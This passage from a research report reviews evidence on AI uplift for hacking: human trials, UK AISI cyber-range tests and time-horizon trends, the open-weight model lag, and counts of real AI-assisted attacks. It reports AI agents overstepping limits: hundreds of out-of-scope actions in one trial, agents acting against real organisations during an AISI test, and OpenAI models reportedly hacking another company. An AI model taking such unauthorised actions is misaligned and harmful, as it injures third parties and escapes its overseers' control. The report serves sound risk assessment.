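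Out-of-scope actions are a serious problem for legitimate testers, who may damage systems or break the law if they touch something the client has not agreed to. The AI users and their agents took 505 such actions, compared with 8 in the other group. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505, but the problem was still widespread among the other AI users. Sometimes the agent tested a forbidden network without being told to. In one case, a participant picked a forbidden network from the agent's suggestions, and the agent treated that choice as permission. Criminals have no permitted scope, so these numbers are better evidence of how hard agents are to control than of how well they attack.

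AI also made more work for the experts who checked the results. The AI users submitted 411 claimed findings and the others submitted 139. The experts rejected about a quarter of the AI users' claims and about a fifth of the rest, so the extra work came mostly from the volume. The AI cost around 5% of what the participants were paid, or less than $10 per participant.

The experiment used only one network and one model, and the group without AI may have been at an artificial disadvantage. In a separate survey of 167 people with testing experience, most of them apparently in China, Yu and colleagues found that 95% had used AI tools for this work in the past year. If the experiment's participants had similar habits, the half without AI had to work without tools they normally relied on. That would make the benefit of AI look larger than it would in a comparison with people used to working without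 it.

### Teams that chose to compete with AI

In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box held a three-day hacking contest called NeuroGrid, with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 teams without AI. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the teams without AI.

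The company's main figure is a solve rate 3.2 times as high for AI teams as for human teams. Among the top 5% of teams, it was 1.69 times as high. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

Teams chose whether to enter with AI, so this was not a randomised experiment, although Hack The Box calls it a "controlled comparison". Connecting an agent to the contest takes some skill and effort, so the people who did it may have been more committed than the average human team. More than half of the human teams solved nothing. The company's briefing also doesn't describe any check that the human teams didn't use chatbots. If some did, the real advantage of AI might be larger than the contest suggests.

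The company was more careful about its 2026 contest, in which 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* notes that this does not prove the agents caused the better results. The same caution applies to NeuroGrid. The company also advises employers to invest in training in both cybersecurity and the use of AI, and it sells both kinds of training.

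The figure of 3.2 depends partly on the company's method, which was to calculate the ratio of AI to human solve rates for each challenge and then average the ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 4% and 0.5% solve a hard one. The ratios are 2 and 8, so their average is 5, although the AI teams solved only about twice as many challenges in total. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates in NeuroGrid were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7.

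Reports differ on whether the AI teams were faster. Hack The Box reports that they were 43% faster, based on the median time of the teams that solved each challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average. Both could be right, since a few very slow teams raise an average much more than a median. In its press release, Hack The Box says that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than human ones and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Among the top 5%, AI teams were about four times as fast.

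### Why the results differ

| Study | AI | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | Mostly GPT-4o, as an assistant | Novices and experts | Novices twice as fast, experts about the same |
| Che and colleagues | Code from mid-2025 models | Novices | Almost one step further |
| RAND | Leading 2025 models, as chatbots | Novices and technical people | Gains mostly insignificant |
| Hack The Box | Agents, November 2025 | Teams that chose to use AI | Higher solve rate, smaller lead at the top |
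| Yu and colleagues | Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, 2026 | Mostly experienced testers | Mean score 2.5 times as high |

The age of the models explains part of the pattern. Participants in the RAND trial had 2025 models. The difficulty disappeared when the researchers tried 2026 models on the same challenges.

The kind of tool probably matters as much. A chatbot's usefulness depends heavily on how well the user describes the problem. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking contest who could ask an AI assistant for help. The study found that vague or incomplete prompts, rather than the model's reasoning, often limited how much the assistant helped. Some beginners kept repeating a request in the hope of a better answer.

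Tang and colleagues also gave the contest's 17 new challenges to AI agents working without people. The best of 12 combinations of agent and model would have come second, at a cost of $96. This comparison holds the date and the challenges constant, so it isolates the effect of the tool better than RAND's retest does, though not completely, because the participants could choose from a range of models and all the agents used Claude.

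The effect of participants' skill is harder to interpret. In the RAND trial, Basque's experiment and NeuroGrid, weaker people or teams seemed to gain more than stronger ones, though in RAND's case the difference could be chance. The testers Yu and colleagues recruited were mostly experienced but still gained a great deal. This may be because a chatbot mainly supplies knowledge, which an expert already has, while an agent also does the work. An expert with eight hours to test a network can use the extra labour at least as well as a beginner.

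Skill with AI also differs from skill in hacking. In the university contest, some participants who knew little about hacking but had used AI for security problems before scored competitively, while others with a fair knowledge of hacking but little experience with AI solved few challenges. The groups were small and rated their own expertise, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

The tasks and the scoring differed too. RAND mainly measured whether people completed a whole chain of steps, so missing one step could mean that the earlier ones didn't count. Yu and colleagues gave points for every confirmed finding, which favours a tool that can test many things quickly. They also chose a model that would seldom refuse requests during authorised testing, whereas half of RAND's AI users had at least one request refused.

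The results are therefore compatible. Chatbots from 2025 probably helped non-experts a little, and agents from 2026 helped experienced testers a lot. None of these experiments randomly assigned novices to work with or without a 2026 agent, so they lack the evidence most needed to judge whether AI now turns beginners into capable attackers.

### Defenders, motives and other missing conditions

In all of these experiments, nobody was actively defending the targets. The network that Yu and colleagues built had firewalls, but no one was there to notice an intruder and shut them out. In a real company, an agent that tries hundreds of things in an hour may set off alarms that a patient human would avoid. AI may also help the people who respond to those alarms. For both reasons, Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, though they acknowledge that these would be much more complex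 and expensive, and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

The participants were also not criminals. In one early study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta tested its Llama 3 model with 62 of its own employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Yu's participants each received about $150. They did not risk prison or stand to collect a ransom, so they may have given up sooner than a criminal would, or taken risks that a criminal would avoid. They had a fixed time and an assigned target, whereas a criminal can spend months on an attack or move on to an easier victim. None of the experiments tested whether AI helps an attacker sell stolen data or get a victim to pay.

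Some of the difficulties affect trials of AI in any field. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run such trials in cybersecurity, biology and other fields. The interviewees described models that changed during a trial, so that early and late participants did not use the same AI. They also found it difficult to keep a comparison group from using AI, because it is built into so many everyday tools. If members of that group use it anyway, the trial will underestimate AI's effect.

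The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, fewer than RAND's. Three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. A company or government that found AI made people much better at hacking would have good reason to keep the details secret, so the published results may be less alarming than the unpublished ones.

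## Tests of AI systems attacking simulated networks alone

Tests of an AI agent by itself show how much of an attack it can carry out when a person supplies only the goal. Like RAND's retest, they do not measure uplift. Testers can repeat them with each new model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned RAND's trial, has run such tests since 2023. In early 2024, the models it tested completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. In November 2026, a model from OpenAI broke into a well-protected simulated company network in all 12 attempts.

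### Short tasks and cyber ranges

AISI has a suite of 96 short hacking tasks. Each gives the model a self-contained target and tests a particular skill, such as reverse engineering a program or finding a flaw in a website. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would normally need to solve them. It uses a set of 70 to compare models over time.

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks in the set |
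|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, models were by then completing apprentice-level tasks about 50% of the time. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks.

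AISI at first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges. According to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute moved on to building its own simulated networks because the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and hardly represented the monitoring that real defenders do.

These simulated networks are called cyber ranges. AISI's published comparisons most often use "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and must work through a chain of steps, so one difficult step can end a run. The score doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for that step or lost track of its plan.

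Results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. They measure this in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. AISI usually allows 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and up to 100 million for a run on The Last Ones. A run that used all 100 million cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### What a cyber time horizon measures

Success rates are hard to compare across tests because they depend on how difficult the tasks are. Researchers therefore also calculate a cyber time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do the hacking tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate.

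AISI measures the length of each short task by how long it takes a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on all of them and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This is not how long the model worked, and it doesn't mean that the model failed every longer task. Some tasks that people finish quickly are hard for AI, and some that take people longer are easy for it.

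AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. These rates would multiply the horizon by 2.8 and 5.9 a year, respectively.

Part of the drop in the estimated doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months may come from the choice of dates. The *Trends Report* describes growth from early 2023, when the horizon was under ten minutes, and calls eight months an upper bound. The later estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Fitting a curve only to this faster period gives a shorter doubling time. Leaving out any single model still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also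 calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above both of AISI's trend lines. The suite contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth whenever AISI removed the token limit.

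Scores this high make it hard to calculate the horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Unless some tasks are long enough for the model to fail, testers can tell only that the horizon is long. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

### A separate estimate and a worked example

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made its own estimate of how fast AI offensive cyber capabilities are growing, using 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that they have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of about three hours.

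Lyptus measured horizons at a 50% success rate and AISI at 80%. The lower rate gives a longer horizon for the same model, so the lengths are not comparable. The doubling times are easier to compare, and 5.7 months is reasonably close to 4.7 given that the tasks, dates and success rates all differed.

To see what such a rate means, suppose a three-hour horizon doubles every 5.7 months. A year contains 12 ÷ 5.7, or about 2.1, doublings:

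3 hours × 2^(12 ÷ 5.7) ≈ 3 × 4.3 ≈ 13 hours

This illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. Small differences in the doubling time also matter a great deal over a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Three-hour horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months (Lyptus, since 2019) | ×2.3 | 7 hours |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | ×2.8 | 8.5 hours |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | ×4.3 | 13 hours |
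| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | ×5.9 | 18 hours |

GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its token budget from two million to ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the same increase would take about ten months of progress. A reported horizon is therefore hard to interpret without the token budget, and attackers with enough money can use more tokens than the testers allowed.

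### The first complete attacks on a range

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI later tested a newer version, which also completed "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It has far fewer steps than The Last Ones but was solved later, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

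| Model | Reported | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

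Ten attempts are too few to rank Mythos Preview above GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. If the two were equally good, a gap at least as wide as six successes to three would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. More importantly, models from two companies succeeded within weeks of each other. AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

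An attacker can repeat an attack that succeeds only three times in ten. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give about an 83% chance of at least one success. In a real network, the failed attempts might alert someone, but nobody was monitoring these ranges.

### Zero Energy

In the summer of 2026, some tests caused real harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cyber test in July. The institute had given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue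 AI models broke free from human control* (2026). In August, OpenAI referred to the "exploiting" of Hugging Face in a statement about its next model.

AISI's newest results, published on 1 December, come from a harder range with no internet access. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

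Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviewed the design. AISI deliberately built a weak route into its earlier ranges, but not into this one. The models were given one goal, to take control of the company's research systems, and had to find their own way in.

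Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median run with GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault, so AISI did not count it as a failure.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building and securing the range, and some coverage compared the two times. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that comparing the time to build a test with the time to pass it doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

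AISI found the models' method more striking than their speed. The models formed hypotheses about how the network's protected services behaved, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. A year earlier, by contrast, GTG-1002 had relied mostly on existing tools.

The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk level. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests a similar ability, though on a simulated network.

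GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it might still fail sometimes, even on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is too large to put down to luck, but AISI said the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

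Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller jump in tests where models look for new flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on challenges rated easy, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". On a range with a single goal, a moderate improvement can take a model from failing every attempt to succeeding every time, if that improvement is enough to get the model past the hardest step.

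### Missing defenders, planted flaws and limited budgets

The most serious objection to these tests is that nobody tries to stop the agent. The Last Ones has no defensive software, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team to investigate alerts or shut an intruder out. A company whose staff noticed something odd within 15 hours might have stopped the median GPT-6.2 Astra run.

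AISI acknowledges that its results do not show how models would do against a defended network, and it has announced that it will add active defences to its ranges. Ghanem was already describing ranges with defensive tools in February 2025, but in July 2026 AISI still listed such tools among the features its ranges lacked.

Critics can also object that the designers planted weaknesses in these networks, which guarantees a way in. An agent that knows it is taking a test may reasonably assume that one exists, but a real company's network might not have one. Zero Energy addresses most of this objection, though less convincingly because of a setup error. According to Zorz, the error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI therefore regards the models as having started with a foothold inside the network. The next version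 will separately test attacks that start outside and inside.

Zero Energy also differed from a real company's network in other ways. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, so an attacker had fewer machines to search, but it also had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old server to exploit. It is hard to say whether it was easier or harder to attack than a typical company's network, and AISI doesn't claim to know. Many of the victims described earlier had failed to fix publicly known flaws, so an attacker can do serious damage without being able to defeat a network like Zero Energy.

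The limits on computing, by contrast, make models look weaker than they are. AISI keeps the 2.5 million token limit on its short tasks so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, recent models would solve so many tasks that the institute could not calculate a horizon. It expects that results on The Last Ones would keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for newer models.

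The software around a model also affects how well it attacks. The consulting firm Booz Allen told 18 American and Chinese models to break into a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos finished. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the model in 15th place matched the leader after the firm gave it extra software for running attacks. AISI uses a simple setup for its short tasks, so its scores probably understate what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

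AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of what the models can do on that range with better software or a larger budget, but they might do worse against a real company, where staff could respond.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally limit help with hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions than the version AISI tested, so an ordinary user could not simply repeat the experiment. The tests show what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, stole it or had special access, and what may be possible later with models that have no effective safeguards.

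### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of hacking ability between leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

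The institute measured the lag by finding an older closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32, then made little further progress and finished about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking when it came out. The gap of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far DeepSeek's model trails on long attacks. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has so few of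 them.

Lyptus found a similar lag of 5.7 months. It also estimated that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, which would mean the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

The shorter lag gives defenders less time before open models catch up with today's best, but the difference in ability may not have shrunk, because progress has also become faster. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, a lag of six to ten months means that the leading models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This rough calculation assumes that open and closed models improve at the same rate.

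The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which could make up for some lack of skill when failed attempts have no consequences.

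The lag matters for misuse because a developer cannot take back an open-weight model. It also cannot ban someone, as Anthropic banned GTG-1002, if they run the model on their own computer. Anyone who has the model's files can also often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Refusals barely affected AISI's tests of the two open models anyway.

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match the April 2026 versions of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November of that year. AISI warned that it could not predict this from its comparison, because those two models had improved so abruptly. It planned to test the next leading candidate, Kimi K3, after that model's files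 were released at the end of July.

Attackers can already use open models, even if these don't match the best closed ones. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the falling cost of such attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

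## Counts of real attacks that used AI

Two collections of cases give some idea of how often attackers use AI against real organisations, which tests on simulated networks cannot show. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, keeps a public register of reported attacks, and Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse. Both show a sharp rise, but they include only cases where someone noticed the AI.

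### A register of 289 reported attacks

Miessler's register, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists cyberattacks since January 2023 for which a published report says the attackers used AI or gives credible grounds for suspecting they did. It had 289 entries on 17 November 2026.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
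| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200 entries, two and a half times as many as 2025.

Each entry has a grade for the strength of the evidence that the attackers used AI. "Confirmed" (146 entries) means the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator reports AI use and has evidence such as the provider's records, recovered prompts or malware that contacts a language model. "Strong" (110 entries) means a credible security firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as code that looks machine-written. "Suspected" (33 entries) means the evidence is thin, such as a single second-hand report or the attacker's own claim.

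An AI company's statement about its own users can be enough for a "confirmed" grade, even if no second party has checked the case. Only 57 entries, about one in five, have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and the register relies on an incident database alone for the remaining 31.

The third column of the table combines 25 attacks that the AI ran on its own with 67 that it ran partly on its own. In the other 197, it assisted a person. The share of attacks in the third column rose from 16% to 45%, which is better evidence of a real change than the rise in the total. If growing interest in AI had only doubled the reporting of every kind of attack, the share would have stayed the same. The evidence is still imperfect, because companies and journalists may be more eager to write about an attack by an AI agent than about a criminal who asked a chatbot to fix a script.

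The register also counts deepfake fraud, in which criminals use AI to imitate a person's face or voice, as a cyberattack. All five entries for 2023 and 10 of the 27 for 2024 have titles that mention deepfakes, cloned voices or swapped faces. Four of the ten from 2024 are labelled as attempts. One entry for 2025 is a romance scam that used AI images of Brad Pitt. Many of these crimes and attempted crimes involve no break-in, so they provide little evidence about whether AI helps people hack.

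Five more of the 2024 entries are the state-linked groups that Microsoft and OpenAI described that February. Their joint announcement reported no significant attacks, but it accounts for almost a fifth of the year's total. The register also appears to include the British ransomware seller whose products Anthropic did not connect to any attack. The 289 entries are perhaps better described as reported cases of misuse.

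Miessler explains on the register's front page that its counts "show what got noticed and written up", which is different from what happened. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, his announcement of the project, Miessler (2026) wrote that he had certainly missed some cases and got others wrong. He had built the site over the previous few weeks, so he had to look for cases from 2023 long after they happened, while reports from 2026 were fresh. That alone could make attacks in the early years look rarer than they were.

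### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated checks and human investigators had found the accounts. The study included only accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods, so the 832 are neither all the accounts Anthropic banned nor a random sample of them. An account banned after one suspicious request would probably have left too little to analyse.

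The researchers summarised what each account had done and extracted 13,873 uses of the catalogued techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how dangerous the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or possible damage.

Anthropic's score adds these components instead of multiplying them, because multiplying would give zero whenever one was missing. Someone who builds working malware but never seems to use it would then score zero, and Anthropic wants to catch that person early. Adding makes sense for a company deciding which users to investigate, but it means that a high score does not show that an attack took place, let alone succeeded.

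The most common use was malware development, which 560 accounts (67.3%) attempted. This broad category includes custom scripts and tools for managing many online accounts automatically. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for moving between machines inside a network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, which gives such techniques a heavy weight.

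In the study, the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Nearly all of this change was from low risk to medium, since very few accounts were high-risk. Anthropic shared the first 11 months of data, covering 793 accounts, with the American telecoms company Verizon. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), Anthropic rated less than 1% of them, or at most seven accounts, as high or critical.

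The users' activities changed much less than their risk scores. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most popular techniques stayed largely the same. Activity shifted somewhat towards work inside networks. Searching a system for user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data by 6.2%, while developing tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These shifts are consistent with the change in risk scores, but they are small compared with the jump of more than 20 percentage points.

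Guru and colleagues also write that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. That may well be true, but a sample chosen for its detailed records can't establish growth.

### How better detection can raise a count

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. In August 2025, near the middle of the study period, Anthropic reported that it was building a classifier to catch attacks like the extortion of 17 organisations. Such a classifier should find more people who use Claude inside a victim's network, and those people tend to have higher scores.

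To see how large the effect could be, suppose 1,000 attackers use a company's model each year, 800 to write tools and 200 to work inside networks. In the first year, the company catches 10% of each group. It then improves its checks, mainly for activity inside networks, and catches 12% of the tool writers and 40% of those working inside networks.

| | Attackers in each year | Caught in year 1 | Caught in year 2 |
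|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tools | 800 | 80 | 96 |
| Working inside networks | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 176 |
| Share working inside networks | 20% | 20% | 45% |

In this invented example, the company's count rises by 76% and the more serious group grows from a fifth of the cases to almost half, even though the attackers have not changed. A rise of this size therefore needs other evidence before anyone can treat it as a rise in attacks. The example does not show that detection explains Anthropic's results or Miessler's.

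Counts based on what providers detect can also miss growth in attackers' use of AI. If attackers moved from Claude to an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic would ban fewer accounts even if their use of AI stayed the same or increased. Each provider sees only its own users, and victims can rarely tell whether an attacker had help from AI.

Public attention affects the register more than it affects Anthropic's data. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects news reports automatically, notes that AI incidents of all kinds have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Some of the rise in reported attacks could similarly come from more writing about AI.

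Automated collections can also count a report about attacks as an attack. The OECD monitor, for example, has a separate entry for Anthropic's study of 832 accounts, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026). An MIT tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit them. Adding such sources together would produce a larger total, but not necessarily identify more attacks.

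Working out what share of attacks use AI requires checking each attack in a set for AI use. Miessler's register and Anthropic's study can't give that share, because the register leaves out attacks without AI and every account in the study used it. Dividing the register's cases by a total from another source doesn't work either. Verizon examined over 22,000 breaches from a period close to 2025, and the register's 80 cases equal less than 0.4% of that number, but Verizon counts only confirmed thefts or disclosures of data, while the register includes failed attempts and frauds against individuals. Most of Verizon's breaches could also have involved AI without anyone knowing.

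### Whether attacks and losses have risen

Verizon's annual report is one of the broadest collections of breaches, with records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurance brokers, reinsurers and police forces. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more breaches than any earlier edition. Verizon had added contributors and collected much more data in bulk from public extortion campaigns and ransomware groups, so the higher count doesn't prove that breaches became more common.

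Changes in the mix of breaches are more informative. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, making this the most common way in. The 31% includes every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not AI was involved, but several publications misread it as a measure of AI use. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) said in its headline that AI had helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches. *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's national cyber response team, ThaiCERT, repeated the claim.

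Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), encouraged the mistake. It placed the figure "in an AI world" and then said that AI was cutting the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours.

AI may have contributed to the rise, but the report also describes a simpler cause, which is that organisations fell behind in fixing known flaws. The median organisation had 16 flaws to fix from the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, up from 11 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Many of the flaws were old, and attackers don't need AI to exploit a flaw that has been public for years and remains unfixed. Only a fifth of the flaws that attackers exploited almost every day dated from 2024 or 2025.

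The security company Rapid7 (2026) also found an increase, from 71 newly disclosed serious flaws exploited in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The median time between a flaw's publication and its listing in the US government's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5. This supports the view that attackers are moving faster, though the change is much smaller than "months to hours". The catalogue also records when officials list a flaw, which may be some time after the first attack.

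In 43.9% of the incidents Rapid7 investigated in 2025, attackers got in through a valid account that had no second login check, the most common route. Verizon put credential abuse at only 13%, partly because it had started counting some cases under a separate heading for attackers who invent a story to win a victim's trust. The two companies therefore disagree about the leading cause of break-ins in roughly the same year, even though that cause is far easier to establish than whether the attacker used AI.

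The evidence on losses is mixed. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches it covered, up from 44%, but that 69% of the victims did not pay and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. If AI was making extortionists more effective, the effect had not yet appeared in the typical payment. Total losses could still have risen, because the median does not reflect the size of the largest cases and a ransom is often a small part of the cost. Verizon's review of the year mentions a ransomware attack that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks and caused £1.9 billion in damage, and a record $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency thefts by North Korean hackers. It does not attribute either loss to AI.

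Insurers and police could in principle give a better answer, since they see victims who never speak publicly. But Verizon pools their records with those of other contributors, so its report doesn't show separate trends in insurance claims or recorded crime. The US Secret Service warns in a contributed essay that AI agents make attacks "faster, smarter, and more relentless", but it gives no figures. On this evidence, attacks that exploit software flaws and attacks that use ransomware have probably both increased, but there is no sound way to tell how much of either increase is due to AI.

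### The sceptics' case

Verizon's researchers had doubted for some years that attackers' use of AI would measurably affect real incidents, and they asked Anthropic for data partly to test that view. The data persuaded them that attackers use AI at many stages of their work, but they still found little sign that it was producing new kinds of attack.

They counted how many known hacking tools already used each technique the banned users had sought help with. The median was 55 tools. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by one known tool or none. Most users were asking Claude for help with things criminals could already do with existing software, such as disguising a file or deleting evidence of a break-in.

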